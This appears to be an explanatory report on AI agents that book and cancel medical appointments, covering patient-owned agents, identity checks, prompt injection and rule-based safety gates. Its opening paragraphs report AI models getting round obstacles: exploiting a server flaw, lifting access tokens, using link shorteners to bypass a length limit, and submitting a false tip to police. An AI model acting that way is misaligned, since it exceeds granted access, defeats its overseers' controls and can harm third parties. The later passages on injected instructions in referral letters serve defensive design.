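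More capable models found more elaborate ways around obstacles. When a university's public analysis tool returned an error, Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in a script on the server, used it to run its own commands there and finished the calculation. Claude Mythos 5, trying to work out where a photograph was taken, could not click through a local government's property map, so it took access tokens, codes that unlock data, from the map's settings file and queried the server directly. Anthropic had placed a length limit on some of its web tools to block unwanted actions, and several models used link-shortening services to get around it.

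In the best-known case, which involved no obstacle, Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, the model submitted a false tip about seeing a person "matching the description", although the page described no suspect. Its instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but didn't mention submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. According to the police statement in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to*, the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September and the police heard about it on 7 October. The error went unnoticed for 72 days, even though the company was studying its models' behaviour, because the person it could have harmed was not the person using the agent.

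Medical booking sites have many restrictions that an agent could work around. An agent whose goal is a confirmed appointment has a reason to tick Community Health Network's non-emergency box without asking the patient. If a specialist's calendar requires a referral, the agent might pick a visit type that doesn't need one. The Haiku case with the missing confirmation page is probably the closest to everyday booking, because sites differ in which click is final, and an agent that wrongly expects another step will have already booked the appointment.

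None of the reported cases involved a medical booking, and Anthropic didn't disclose how often such incidents occur, so the cases cannot show how often a patient's agent would do this. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It is changing its training to reduce the behaviour and has cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one of the break-ins during cybersecurity tests that Anthropic had disclosed in July, an unreleased model did stop its attack when it identified the target as a real organisation. But a clinic cannot assume that an outside agent will stop when a page is blocked.

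### When patients bring their own agents

This already matters to clinics because patients have started using agents to book appointments. Zocdoc opened its booking system to outside agents in October, after agent traffic had grown nearly thirtyfold since July. By 3 December, Meta's agent Muse could book with Zocdoc's 200,000 or so providers, as Google's Gemini already could (Pennic, 2026, *Zocdoc Integrates Real-Time Booking and Deductible Checks into Meta’s Muse*). Zocdoc says that bookings by agents have doubled about every 12 days since early September. At that pace they would have risen more than a hundredfold in three months, but without a starting number we can't tell what share of all bookings they make up. There is clearly demand, since 47% of patients in a June 2026 survey had used an AI chatbot to search for a provider, up from 31% at the end of 2025 (TechTarget's *Zocdoc, Gemini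 deal lets users book appointments in the chatbot*).

As Bruce reported, Emory's Nabile Safdar sees a choice between blocking these agents and building one's own. Amazon and Delta Air Lines already stop other companies' agents from making purchases on their sites, according to the physician Yusuf Yeşil in *Zocdoc Opens Scheduling Access to Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). A hospital that did the same would keep control of online booking, but it would also have to screen its calls, because the start-up Ferry Health has agents that phone clinics, check that they take the patient's insurance and book a visit. Blocking would also turn away patients who use an agent because they cannot manage the website or the phone queue themselves.

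A hospital that builds its own agent has more information about the patient to work with. Epic, the EHR vendor, offers an assistant called Ask Emmie inside its patient portal, where it can draw on the patient's chart. In TechTarget's *Epic's Ask Emmie offers EHR-backed AI chatbot option for patients*, an Epic director says this makes a big difference to accuracy and safety, but gives no figures. Hospitals that have built or bought their own assistants also cite privacy compliance and direct links to their scheduling tools, according to TechTarget's *3 considerations for health systems adopting AI chatbots*. They also have a commercial motive, because they do not want technology companies to take over their relationship with patients. But someone who sees doctors at three hospitals would need three agents, none of which could compare appointments across all three hospitals. Many such patients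 will presumably prefer a single agent of their own, so a hospital that builds an agent still has to decide how to deal with the ones patients bring.

Zocdoc has taken a third approach by letting outside agents in through an intermediary that registers them. *Will AI agents make your business more valuable or more vulnerable?* (Kharraz, 2026) argues that an agent can recommend a dermatologist but cannot check on its own whether the doctor takes the patient's insurance or is free on Thursday at 10:15. Zocdoc can supply both facts, which should reduce false confirmations and bookings that the patient's insurance will not cover. It also earns a fee for bringing a provider a new patient and can share revenue with some of the agents' developers. Those payments reward Zocdoc and these developers for bookings, whether or not the patient needed that kind of doctor. Yesil argues that an agent can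 match a patient to an open slot but cannot yet judge whether a complex patient belongs in that specialist's schedule.

Any hospital that accepts outside agents has to verify whom each one represents. The usual phone check asks for a name and date of birth, but any agent that has obtained these details can supply them, so a correct answer does not show that the patient sent the agent. Registering the software identifies only the company behind it. A stronger check would have the patient log in and authorise a particular agent, or approve the booking through a phone number already in the patient's record.

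Consent is a separate problem, because a patient who has authorised an agent may not have agreed to a particular appointment. A patient who tells her agent "Find me a skin doctor this week" has not agreed to see a doctor across town on Thursday, much less to cancel a visit she already has. The clinic usually has only the agent's claim that she agreed. Symptom questions also need the patient's own answer. If the clinic asks whether her bleeding has become heavier, an agent that has not asked her may produce a plausible answer.

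The last problem is slot hoarding. People rarely hold five appointments at once because each takes a phone call, but an agent can book five in seconds and cancel four later. A clinic with 300 openings a month can see 300 patients, but if 100 patients' agents each hold three openings, the calendar is full and anyone who phones is told nothing is available. Yesil warns of sudden surges in cancellations and rebookings if patients run several agents at once, but this is a prediction, and there is no count of such cases so far.

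Duplicates can also arise by accident. If the connection drops before an agent receives a reply to its booking request, the agent may send the request again. A well-designed system recognises the second request as a repeat, a property that engineers call idempotency. Postman's *Zocdoc — API Agent Score*, an assessment by a developer-tools company, found no guidance from Zocdoc on repeated requests or on how many requests an agent may send. It concluded that agents could not safely run real workflows there on their own. Zocdoc may well have protections that it does not document publicly, but developers cannot take these into account when designing their agents. A clinic can limit each patient to one open booking per specialty only if it can tell which patient each agent represents.

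### Should risk attach to the action?

Agents that patients use themselves are hard to classify as either consumer or health system agents. By the definition above, an agent that a woman uses to move her chemotherapy appointment is a consumer agent, but its mistakes can have medical consequences. Ferry Health's agents are even harder to classify because they act for the patient but are paid for by insurers and health systems. More than a million people have access to them through contracts with these organizations (Pennic (2026), in *Ferry Health Emerges from Stealth with $9M to Automate Patient Appointment Scheduling*).

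Many tasks in a clinic also carry as little risk as shopping. AWS says health systems attribute up to 60% of patient calls to routine matters such as bookings, refills and opening hours. A wrong answer about where to park makes someone late, and moving a routine eye test by a day does almost no harm. Consumer agents can do serious harm, for example by ordering one wrong item in a meal for a child with a nut allergy. The false murder tip came from a general agent doing what looked like a trivial web task.

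A better measure is the expected harm per task, e × (1 − d) × h, where e is the chance of an error, d is the chance that someone notices in time to correct it, and h is the harm if nobody does. If the restaurant agent gets 2% of bookings wrong and its users catch nine errors in ten, 0.2% of bookings stay wrong. If the clinic's agent gets 0.5% wrong but patients catch two errors in ten, 0.4% stay wrong. The clinic's agent leaves twice as many errors uncorrected even though it makes a quarter as many, and each one is also more harmful.

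Software developers have begun to sort risks this way. API Evangelist, a consultancy that catalogues the interfaces programs use to talk to each other, has marked up Zocdoc's 30 operations to show which ones an agent can safely run alone and which need a human. Only ten of them take an action. But the type of operation is not enough to judge the risk. Cancelling a yearly skin check and cancelling an urgent colonoscopy can be the same tool call with a different appointment number, and the information that separates them is in the patient's record. Requiring human approval for every cancellation would waste staff time on the skin checks, while requiring none would let an agent cancel the colonoscopy without review.

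Risk should be judged by both the action and the patient's circumstances, but the sector is still informative. Patients in a clinic are less likely than consumers elsewhere to recognise an error, and the harm is more likely to be permanent. The agent also cannot always identify harmless calls in advance, since a caller who asks about parking may add that her chest has felt tight since this morning.

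## Limits on what the agent may answer and do

A caller who mentions a tight chest while asking about parking needs urgent help even if the language model misses the remark. Developers can have ordinary program code search each message for phrases such as "chest pain" before the model receives it. They can also decide in advance which questions the agent answers, which tools it has and which records it can open. Such limits are inexpensive and predictable, but they cover only the situations that somebody anticipated.

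### One message through CareConnect

*Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (Hasan, Salman and colleagues, July 2026) describes CareConnect, a scheduling agent that combines most of these limits. The team, at the American University of Beirut, built it on GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. The woman with suspected bowel cancer might log in and type, "Can you move my Thursday appointment to next Friday?"

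Code first compares her message with lists of English and Arabic patterns for emergencies and for requests for treatment advice or a diagnosis. If she had reported severe bleeding and the pattern matched, the code would have sent a fixed emergency reply without calling the model. If she had asked whether to stop her blood thinner, she would have received a standard refusal referring her to a health professional. Her actual message matches none of the patterns, so it goes to the model with the date and time, her verified identity and instructions on what the agent may discuss.

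The model cannot change the calendar directly. It has eight tools, which search for free slots, book, reschedule and cancel appointments, list the patient's own appointments, list the doctors in a department, send emails and look up clinic documents. Each tool has a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields it accepts and their format. For example, if a schema requires a date as year, month and day, code will reject a call that gives the date as "next Friday".

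The model retrieves the woman's appointments from the database, each with an identifier. It then searches for free slots on the Friday, each with an identifier tied to a particular doctor. When she picks one, the rescheduling call must use these identifiers, and code checks the call against the data already retrieved. Language models can easily make up an appointment number that looks right, but this check rejects any call that uses one, which prevents it from changing a stranger's appointment. The program also stops after ten rounds of tool calls, so a model that keeps failing cannot retry indefinitely.

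Before cancelling an appointment, the agent must ask the patient to confirm. Unlike the choice of clinic, this is something she can judge, provided the agent names the appointment. The safeguard is stronger if the code blocks the cancellation until it has recorded a separate "yes". If only the model checks whether she agreed, it could treat "yes, that's the one" as permission to cancel when she was only identifying the appointment.

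The agent can pass all these checks and still do the wrong thing. If an earlier mistake put the woman in the haemorrhoid clinic, CareConnect would move her to another real slot in the same clinic, with every identifier correct.

### How CareConnect performed

Hasan and colleagues tested the agent on 680 synthetic scenarios, using an invented database of 30 patients and 60 healthcare providers. It completed 624 of them, or 91.8%, and 94.8% of its 3,462 tool calls were correct. Its lowest success rate, 88.5%, was for rescheduling and cancelling. Of the 56 failures, 21 came from conflicting demands, such as a request for a particular doctor on a day when that doctor had no openings. In another 18, the model lost track of details from earlier in a long conversation. Eleven came from ambiguous dates, including "next Friday" said on a Thursday, so the agent sometimes got simple requests like the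 woman's wrong. A newer model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, but it would not improve the pattern filter.

The researchers report that the format and integrity checks caught every faulty tool call before it reached the database. Such checks would probably miss a misread date, however, because the wrong Friday is also a valid date. Some of those errors may have been in searches, which don't change the database.

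The agent passed 144 of the 150 safety scenarios, which covered emergencies, requests for medical advice or a diagnosis, and requests outside its scope. Six failures are too few to pin down the true rate. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed failure rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.04 and n = 150, the interval runs from about 1.8% to 8.5%, or from one failure in 54 cases to one in 12.

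Even this range applies only to scenarios like those in the test. The same team designed the filter and the scenarios, and real patients may describe an emergency in words that neither contains. Hasan and colleagues write that the agent correctly identified emergencies such as chest pain and suspected stroke, but they give no separate count for emergencies. They also do not describe the six failures, so a failure could be a missed stroke or an answer to a harmless off-topic question.

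The comparison with human staff is weaker still. The researchers put a receptionist's success rate at 85% and the cost at $0.75 per call, compared with about three cents for the agent. The receptionist figures are industry estimates from vendors' web pages, not the researchers' own measurements, and the $0.75 is an hourly wage of $15 divided by 20 calls. The researchers credit the agent's higher score partly to "perfect memory", although losing track of the conversation was its second most common failure.

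### Rules in a prompt and rules in code

A developer can also write the rules into the prompt, the text instructions given to the model. *Agentic-AI Healthcare* (Shehab, 2025) does this in a research prototype with separate agents for symptoms, medication and appointments. The appointment agent's prompt lists symptoms, along with jokes, as unrelated to scheduling, and includes an instruction to label such messages "invalid". The agent's output has no field for reporting an emergency. The medication agent's prompt, however, includes an instruction to escalate any mention of blood in the stool. If the woman mentions her bleeding, the response depends on which agent receives her message.

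Under the appointment prompt, the model must also judge from context whether the requester is authorised. Separate code in the prototype controls access to records by role, so a wrong judgement would not necessarily expose anyone's data. But a persuasive caller may be able to influence the model's judgement, whereas CareConnect takes the patient's identity from the login.

Guan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Post-discharge Gap*, argue that safety rules in prompts are fragile because the model has to interpret them, other instructions can override them, and a violation leaves no record. Their system, Healink, answers patients' questions after they leave hospital. A safety router checks each question for hard-coded warning signs, including chest pain, severe bleeding and suicidal thoughts, and sends any question that contains one straight to a clinician. For other questions,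 the model drafts a reply, and a rule written in code blocks the draft if it discusses a drug the patient has not been prescribed.

When the researchers removed the prescription check, the replies scored 0.61 points lower on a ten-point scale of agreement with physicians' answers. The score mainly reflects how much of the physicians' information a reply contains, so it is a weak measure of safety. Guan and colleagues do not report how many emergencies the router catches.

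Both teams stress that their filters are deterministic, so the same input always gets the same response. This makes the filters easy to test and audit, but it also means that a filter fails every patient who uses a phrase missing from its list. Rules in code are still better for actions such as cancelling, where the program can check an exact condition. It is harder to write such a condition for recognising an emergency from a patient's own words.

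### What fixed patterns miss

The woman might write, "The toilet has been red since this morning and I had to sit down on the bathroom floor," which describes heavy bleeding and near-fainting without using either term. She might also reply "yes, much worse than last week" to a question about bleeding, which a filter that reads one message at a time cannot interpret. On a voice call, a transcription error can make the filter miss an emergency.

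*ECHO* (Külçe, Esen and colleagues, 2026), a health assistant for people with chronic conditions, adds a second filter for such cases. Its fixed rules catch explicit crises in less than a millisecond, and a small trained classifier then classifies the remaining messages by meaning. In a test on 508 Turkish health queries, the classifier caught 90.6% of unsafe ones and let through 87.0% of safe ones. The unsafe queries it missed tended to be serious problems phrased as routine questions, which is how a patient might raise one while booking a visit.

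About half of the test queries were unsafe. The share is far lower on a scheduling line because few callers mention any symptom, as Mukherjee and colleagues found. The table applies the test's rates to 10,000 messages, of which 100 are assumed to be unsafe. The other three filters are general language models that the researchers used for comparison.

| Filter | Unsafe messages caught, out of 100 | Safe messages stopped, out of 9,900 |
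|---|---|---|
| ECHO's classifier | 91 | 1,290 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86 | 1,450 |
| Qwen3 32B | 79 | 1,550 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94 | 5,500 |

The model that catches the most unsafe messages also stops more than half of the safe ones. Even ECHO's classifier would stop about 14 harmless messages for each unsafe one it caught. Ordinary booking requests are probably easier to recognise as safe than the health questions in the test, so both models could stop far fewer harmless messages in practice.

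Keyword searches have the same problem. *Documenting Trofinetide Treatment Phenotypes in Rett Syndrome with a Dual-LLM Consensus Pipeline* (2026) examined clinical notes for diarrhoea in patients taking a drug for a rare neurological disorder. A keyword search found 93.6% of the relevant notes, but only 28.2% of the notes it flagged were relevant. Doctors also write "diarrhoea" when the symptom has stopped, when the patient does not have it, or when they warn that it may occur. A language model instructed to look for severe, active cases was right in 70.0% of the notes it flagged, but it found only 59.6% of the relevant ones.

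False alarms on a scheduling line especially affect people who are already ill. A cardiology patient who writes "I need a follow-up for the chest pain I had in May" may get an emergency message instead of an appointment. If she tries again, she may learn to leave out "chest pain", even on a day when she has it. False alarms also lengthen the wait for a nurse.

A language model can look for meaning as well as keywords, but *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models performing triage focus on the patient's first complaint and fail to account for later information. The woman's first complaint is that Thursday does not suit her, so a model might miss the importance of what she says next. A hospital can run a fixed list and a model side by side and act if either finds a warning sign, which catches more emergencies but also produces more false alarms.

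Refusing to give medical advice can also harm patients. If the woman asks whether to stop her blood thinner before a colonoscopy, a scheduling agent is right not to answer, but she may guess if nobody at the clinic receives the question. CareConnect can pass on the clinic's written instructions for common laboratory tests, such as whether to fast, which answers some questions without requiring a medical opinion from the model. TechTarget reports that Epic's Ask Emmie also takes questions about symptoms. Hasan and colleagues count a refusal of medical advice as a success, so their results do not measure what patients lose when the agent declines to answer.

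### Instructions hidden in incoming text

Health system agents also read referral letters, faxes and messages from other organisations. A language model receives this material and its own instructions as text, and it cannot reliably tell which sentences to follow. A letter might tell the agent to mark the referral urgent or send the patient's record elsewhere. This form of prompt injection takes little effort, because anyone with a clinic's fax number can send text that its agent will read. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a governance framework for agents, lists a similar risk with insurance systems, where attackers could craft inputs that make an agent misreport whether a patient is eligible for cover.

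Doctors write letters to make requests, so an agent cannot ignore every request in a letter. A family doctor may ask a clinic to cancel an appointment in June and see the patient within two weeks. The agent should treat this as information about what the doctor wants. For example, a model with no tools can read the letter and fill in fixed fields for the patient, the reason, the urgency and the request. Code can then check that the sender is entitled to ask and that the patient has an open referral, and put the cancellation through the usual confirmation. The letter cannot give the agent a new tool or permission, but it can still contain a false claim of urgency, which might also fool a human reader.

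Searching incoming text for suspicious phrases offers limited protection. ECHO uses fixed patterns to detect attempts to override its instructions, but Külçe and colleagues acknowledge that people can easily evade keyword filters by rephrasing. Shehab's prompts include instructions to reject manipulation, but the model may follow the manipulative text instead.

Since some hidden instructions will get through, hospitals should limit the damage an agent can do. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a guide for academic medical centres, recommends least privilege, or giving each agent only the access its task requires. Hospitals can enforce this through SMART on FHIR, a system for granting software specific permissions for each type of record. A rescheduling agent might have permission to read Slots and to read and update Appointments, but no access to medication lists. The server then refuses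 any other request, even if a hidden instruction led the agent to make it. The guide warns that many commercial tools request broad access at the start because this simplifies integration.

In AGENTSAFE's example, a diagnostic agent has read-only access to the EHR and can open records only for patients assigned to the clinician making the request. A booking agent needs write access. Permission to update an Appointment can let the agent cancel it as well as change its details, so the tool's own code has to distinguish the two. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* sets out the approval needed for prior authorization requests, medication changes and clinical orders, but its table has no entry for booking or cancelling a visit, so hospitals have to set that rule themselves.

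### What EHR vendors allow

EHR vendors also restrict what agents can change. Epic's restrictions matter most in the United States, where it had 42.3% of the acute care market in 2024, according to TechTarget's *Epic controls 42% of the US EHR market*. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced a connection between ChatGPT and Epic's records in *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT*. Clinicians can use it to review notes, medications and test results. The connection is read-only, so it cannot update records, place orders or message patients, according to OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex*.

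Other software can book appointments in Epic through a dedicated function. *Epic Appointment Booking, Cancellation, and Rescheduling*, a developer guide from the software company Mindbowser, explains that the agent first searches for openings under rules the hospital has set up. It then books with an appointment identifier from the search results, much as in CareConnect. The guide warns that Epic can return a success code and an error message together. An agent that checks only the code would give the patient a false confirmation. The guide also advises developers to use the most general visit type when nothing else matches, so that the patient is not turned away. Passing the case to staff would be safer for a patient with an urgent referral.

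Support for cancelling appointments varies. Argonaut's *Patient Scheduling*, a guide to using FHIR for bookings, covers booking and cancelling. But MuleSoft's *Appointment Scheduling Integration*, the documentation for a product that connects scheduling software to EHRs, states that the product does not support cancellation in Epic. An agent using it could book the woman a new appointment, but staff would have to cancel the old one. According to Oracle's *Appointment* documentation, outside software can create appointments and update their status, though each health system chooses which clinicians and locations to make available.

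Epic's approval process also makes it harder for an agent to gain new powers unnoticed. Under Epic's developer guidelines, a hospital must download an app's registration before its system will authorise the functions listed there. Once the app is marked ready for use, the developer must register again to make any changes to the registration. Epic's terms of use make developers solely responsible for the consequences of their products, including data saved incorrectly to patients' records.

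Restrictions can also push developers towards riskier methods, such as automating an EHR's screens. At a conference in November, the interoperability specialist Brendan Keeler pointed out that software operating the screens can sometimes do more than software using the EHR's official interfaces (Deans, 2026, *Epic plans incoming and outgoing AI-agent connections for 2027*). If a hospital gives an agent a staff member's login, the agent can do whatever that person can do on screen, even if permissions on the official interface are narrow. Epic plans to let outside agents connect directly in 2027 but has not said which functions they will be able to use. Its own agents can already carry out tasks in other companies' applications (Landi, 2026, *Epic launches Connectors to link its AI tools with third-party apps*). A narrow, supported function for cancelling one identified appointment would be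 safer than leaving developers to automate the screens.

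## Checking each action before it is carried out

A function that can only cancel one appointment keeps an agent away from everything else, but it works the same way for an urgent colonoscopy as for a yearly skin check. If the agent has permission and the request has the right format, the EHR carries it out. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) studied this kind of error in a simulated airline booking system whose tools accept any well-formed request. When GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, handled the bookings, 78% of its failures left the wrong result in the database without producing an error message.

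To prevent such errors, developers can require a separate program to approve each action the agent proposes. The program, which Reddy and colleagues call a gate, reads the current record, applies a written rule to the proposed tool call, and either allows the call or returns it with a reason. One of their gates allows a cancellation only if the fare, timing and insurance qualify. Four gates raised the share of successful attempts from 29.6% to 42.0%, and the share of tasks the agent got right in all five attempts from 8% to 26%. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, also attempted forbidden changes, and the same gates raised its success rate from 61.2% to 71.6%.

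Gates also help when someone gives the agent false information. In one task, the user lied about a time to get a forbidden cancellation. Agents without gates handled this correctly at most once in 16 attempts, while agents with gates did so every time, because the gate read the facts from the database.

### Five gates and four verdicts

ClinGuard, the Duke framework for supervising coordination agents, applies this idea to hospitals. The agent drafts referrals, messages and tasks, but it cannot write to a record or contact anyone. A rule-based layer, which Wu and colleagues call the sentinel, checks each draft. Separate connectors carry out what the sentinel approves, each with only the permissions its task needs.

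The sentinel checks transactions, which are attempts to move a task from one defined state to another, such as from "packet drafted" to "packet sent". A file for each type of task lists the possible states, the moves between them, the documents each move needs, and the states that end the task. The task's state does not change just because an agent writes "I have sent the referral".

Each proposal passes through five gates in order. The last column of the table gives invented examples.

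| Gate | What it checks | A proposal it should stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope, privacy and permissions | Whether the agent may handle this patient's data and this kind of action | An agent for one ward opens a record from another |
| 2. Evidence | Whether every claim points to a source | "The patient no longer needs oxygen", with no reading to support it |
| 3. Pathway and policy | Whether the move is allowed and its prerequisites are in place | Sending a packet without a mandatory form |
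| 4. Completeness and consistency | Whether the proposal has all its parts and they agree | The packet names one facility and the message goes to another |
| 5. Risk and accountability | How risky the action is, who is responsible and who must sign | Choosing a facility without the case manager's signature |

The checks run in order, stopping at the first failure, and end in one of four verdicts. "Approve" releases the action to a connector. "Revise" returns the proposal to the agent with a list of what to fix. "Escalate" sends the case to a named person. "Veto" blocks a prohibited action and also sends the case to a named person.

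The sentinel checks each proposal against a snapshot of the patient's data. Before the agent proposes anything, the system saves the data with a time stamp and computes a hash, a short code that changes if any of the data changes. The proposal includes this code, so the sentinel can reject one that relies on an older snapshot. Reviewers can also see later what data the system had at the time of the decision. But the snapshot doesn't include later changes, so the calendar itself still has to block double bookings.

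Every verdict goes into a log, along with the evidence, the version of each rule and the options the agent rejected. Each entry contains the hash of the one before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Wu and colleagues call the log tamper-evident but do not claim it is tamper-proof. An administrator with enough access could delete the newest entries, or replace both the log and the software that verifies it. The framework therefore requires the hospital to publish the latest hash regularly to an outside witness, keep the log on storage that cannot be overwritten, and give its oversight staff a read-only copy. These measures do not check whether the entries are accurate, so the log can still contain a wrong phone number.

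### Placing a patient in a nursing facility

Wu and colleagues have built only one task so far, finding a place in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and rehabilitation after a hospital stay. They plan to add five more, including specialty referrals.

In the paper's worked example, a doctor orders a patient's discharge at 14:02. Within a minute, the system has saved a snapshot that includes the patient's active medications, latest kidney test and discharge documents. To draft the packet for facilities, the agent needs the patient's insurance details and an up-to-date medication list. The agent considers two facilities and rejects both, because the one closest to the family has not shown that it can provide the care the patient needs, and the other can give intravenous antibiotics but is outside the insurer's network.

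The agent then proposes submitting the packet, but it lacks a Preadmission Screening and Resident Review (PASRR) form. Some patients in the United States need this screening for serious mental illness or intellectual disability before they can enter a nursing facility. The pathway gate returns "revise", with an instruction to attach the form. The system drafts a task for staff to complete it, and the log records that the case manager has yet to sign. No facility has received anything. Without the gate, a facility might have noticed the missing form hours later and sent the packet back. Adding the form will not by itself secure a bed, because both facilities still have the problems the agent noted, and a person must still confirm the choice of destination.

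Once staff attach the form, the proposal goes through the gates again and the packet can go out. If a facility does not acknowledge the packet within four hours, the case goes to a case manager. The facility then reviews the packet and accepts or declines the patient.

The end of a case needs a careful definition. In the example's pathway file, a declined request counts as closure, but the separate list of outcomes is stricter and accepts only an acceptance or a documented alternative. A hospital that relied on the pathway file alone could close the case after a refusal, while the patient was still in a hospital bed and nobody was looking for another place.

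### What the fault tests found

Wu and colleagues tested the sentinel by taking proposals from the agent and damaging each one in five ways. They made 1,000 faulty versions from 200 proposals based on synthetic patients, and 500 from 100 proposals based on MIMIC-IV, a collection of real, de-identified hospital records. An interception counted only if the expected check fired on the faulty proposal and not on the original, so a sentinel that blocked everything would score zero.

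| Injected fault | Intercepted, synthetic records | Intercepted, MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Missing prerequisite | 56.5% | 37.0% |
| Invented policy identifier | 99.0% | 100% |
| Step taken before an earlier checkpoint | 100% | 100% |
| Outdated snapshot | 100% | 100% |
| Partly finished work reported as complete | 100% | 100% |
| All faults | 91.1% | 87.4% |

Scores for missing prerequisites were low because neither set of records contains PASRR forms, so the check also fired on the undamaged proposals. On a strict reading of the scoring rule, this class should have scored zero, so the scoring presumably included cases where the damage triggered a further violation. The damage changed the verdict from "revise" to "block" in 95% of the synthetic cases and 91% of the MIMIC-IV cases. Still, the test cannot measure how well the sentinel separates complete packets from incomplete ones, which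 is probably its main use in a hospital.

The researchers derived the five faults from the gates' own rules, so the results show that the checks work as written, but not how many real errors the rules don't cover. For example, if an agent proposed referring the woman with suspected bowel cancer to a haemorrhoid clinic, with every document attached and every claim sourced, the proposal would contain none of the five faults.

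No transaction in the study was approved. In a separate load test, all 674 transactions ended in a veto or an escalation, partly because forms and insurance records were missing. The agent fixed about two violations in each transaction it revised after feedback, but this was never enough for approval, so the study can't show how often the sentinel would approve sound transactions. If the sentinel behaved this way in a hospital, staff would have to handle every case themselves.

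All the proposals came from one model, GPT-5.4 mini, and nothing ran in live care. The connectors for writing to a commercial EHR do not exist yet. Three of the paper's authors are inventors on a pending patent application that covers the framework, so an independent test would be especially useful. Duke plans a trial.

The governance checks themselves add little delay. They took about a tenth of a second in a typical transaction of 24 to 28 seconds, or less than 1% of the total, and their share rose to about 4% in a simulated surge around nurses' shift changes. These figures exclude the time added indirectly by "revise" verdicts, each of which can send the agent back to its language model. Transactions averaged about 3.5 model calls. Half a minute hardly matters when a discharge takes days, but it is a long wait for someone on the phone.

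### Turning clinical policy into rules

A gate can enforce a policy only if someone can write it as a condition that a program can test. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the safety requirements for three kinds of agent and found that ordinary code could enforce 74% of them, nearly always with simple checks. For an agent working in health records, the share was 60% (34 of 57). A language model wrote that agent's policy, so the share for a real hospital's policy could be higher or lower.

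The requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, and common sense. When the enforceable requirements appeared only in the prompt, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. Enforcing them in code stopped those violations without reducing the share of tasks completed.

Developers can sometimes replace a judgment with measurements. ClinGuard treats a patient as haemodynamically unstable, meaning the circulation is failing, if mean arterial pressure stays below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes, if the patient is on drugs to raise blood pressure, or if blood lactate is at least 4 mmol/L. If both the pressure readings and the drug data are missing, the case goes to the senior doctor. When the answer is only in written notes, a small classifier can estimate it, but the system treats any estimate with less than 90% confidence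 as unknown. That cutoff is a starting value that each hospital has to adjust.

This makes the decision repeatable but leaves out what a clinician notices at the bedside. A patient whose pressure stays at 66 passes the first test even if she looks much worse to a nurse than she did an hour ago. Referrals have the same problem. A rule can send everyone over 50 with rectal bleeding and anaemia to the bowel clinic, but it cannot list every combination of symptoms that would worry an experienced coordinator.

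Policies that can be reduced to rules still have to be written as code. Hong and colleagues wrote code for 23 of the 88 rules in their health record policy. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) used a language model to translate the same policy into executable rules. A parser then checked the rules for errors and contradictions, and another model checked their meaning. The generated rules covered more of the policy than the handwritten code did.

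When Mondl and colleagues applied the rules to recorded runs of the benchmark's ordinary tasks, the rules also blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which an agent tried to change a record. The researchers present this as a strength because they were measuring coverage, but an agent under these rules could do little except read records. The two rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before each change. This is sensible when a patient is on the line, but the recorded agents apparently had no one to ask. Another rule, copied from the benchmark's software, seems to have accepted only orders marked "stat", the highest urgency, so in a hospital it would block every routine referral. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers who find the rules too strict may switch off the protection altogether.

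### When a rule is wrong

A gate can apply its rule consistently and still block the wrong actions, because the rule itself may be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes this as the difference between determinism and correctness. In the airline test, all 161 cancellations blocked by one gate broke the policy, but 40 of the 42 changes blocked by the baggage allowance gate were correct. In healthcare, a gate would just as strictly enforce a rule that delays cancer diagnoses by holding urgent bowel referrals until the stool test comes back.

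Before a ClinGuard rule can block anything, tests must show that it fires on cases it should catch, does not fire on legitimate ones, and abstains when the data are inconclusive. After every change, the system replays stored transactions. Staff review any that the new version blocks for the first time, and a named person must approve any that it newly allows. *ToolGuardian* recommends adding scenarios written by people who did not write the rules, which would address the main weakness of ClinGuard's fault test.

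Rules also go out of date, for instance when an insurer changes the documents it requires. Each rule in ClinGuard therefore has an owner, a version number and a review cycle. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the software can record this work but cannot supply the people to do it. A hospital that replaces one referral coordinator with an agent that has several hundred rules may still need the coordinator to maintain them.

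Developers must also decide what happens if the gate breaks. ClinGuard fails closed, so it authorises nothing if it cannot verify the rule version or write to the log. The airline gates fail open, so the original tool call goes ahead. Failing closed is better for cancellations, since the patient keeps the appointment. For new urgent bookings, patients would have to wait during an outage, so the hospital needs staff who can take over.

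Even when a check correctly blocks an action, the agent may not recover. In one airline task, the same check kept blocking the agent, which failed all five attempts. The passenger would at least know that nothing had changed, but a hospital patient might not if the agent was working through a list of referrals overnight.

### A second language model as the checker

Rules miss errors of meaning, so developers can have a second language model check the agent's work. Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, compared the two approaches at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Six models documented 48 invented cases, which included telling doctors about findings and tracking whether patients had received recommended follow-up. For 43 of the cases, the researchers also made a version with one plausible but misleading document, such as a transfer letter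 that named the wrong side of the body. They classed an error as serious if it could immediately affect care.

| Safeguard | Runs with a serious error | Unnecessary blocks in 546 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions only | 19.4% | 0 |
| Permissions and 11 rules | 16.7% | 125 |
| Permissions, rules and a checking model | 13.2% | 404 |

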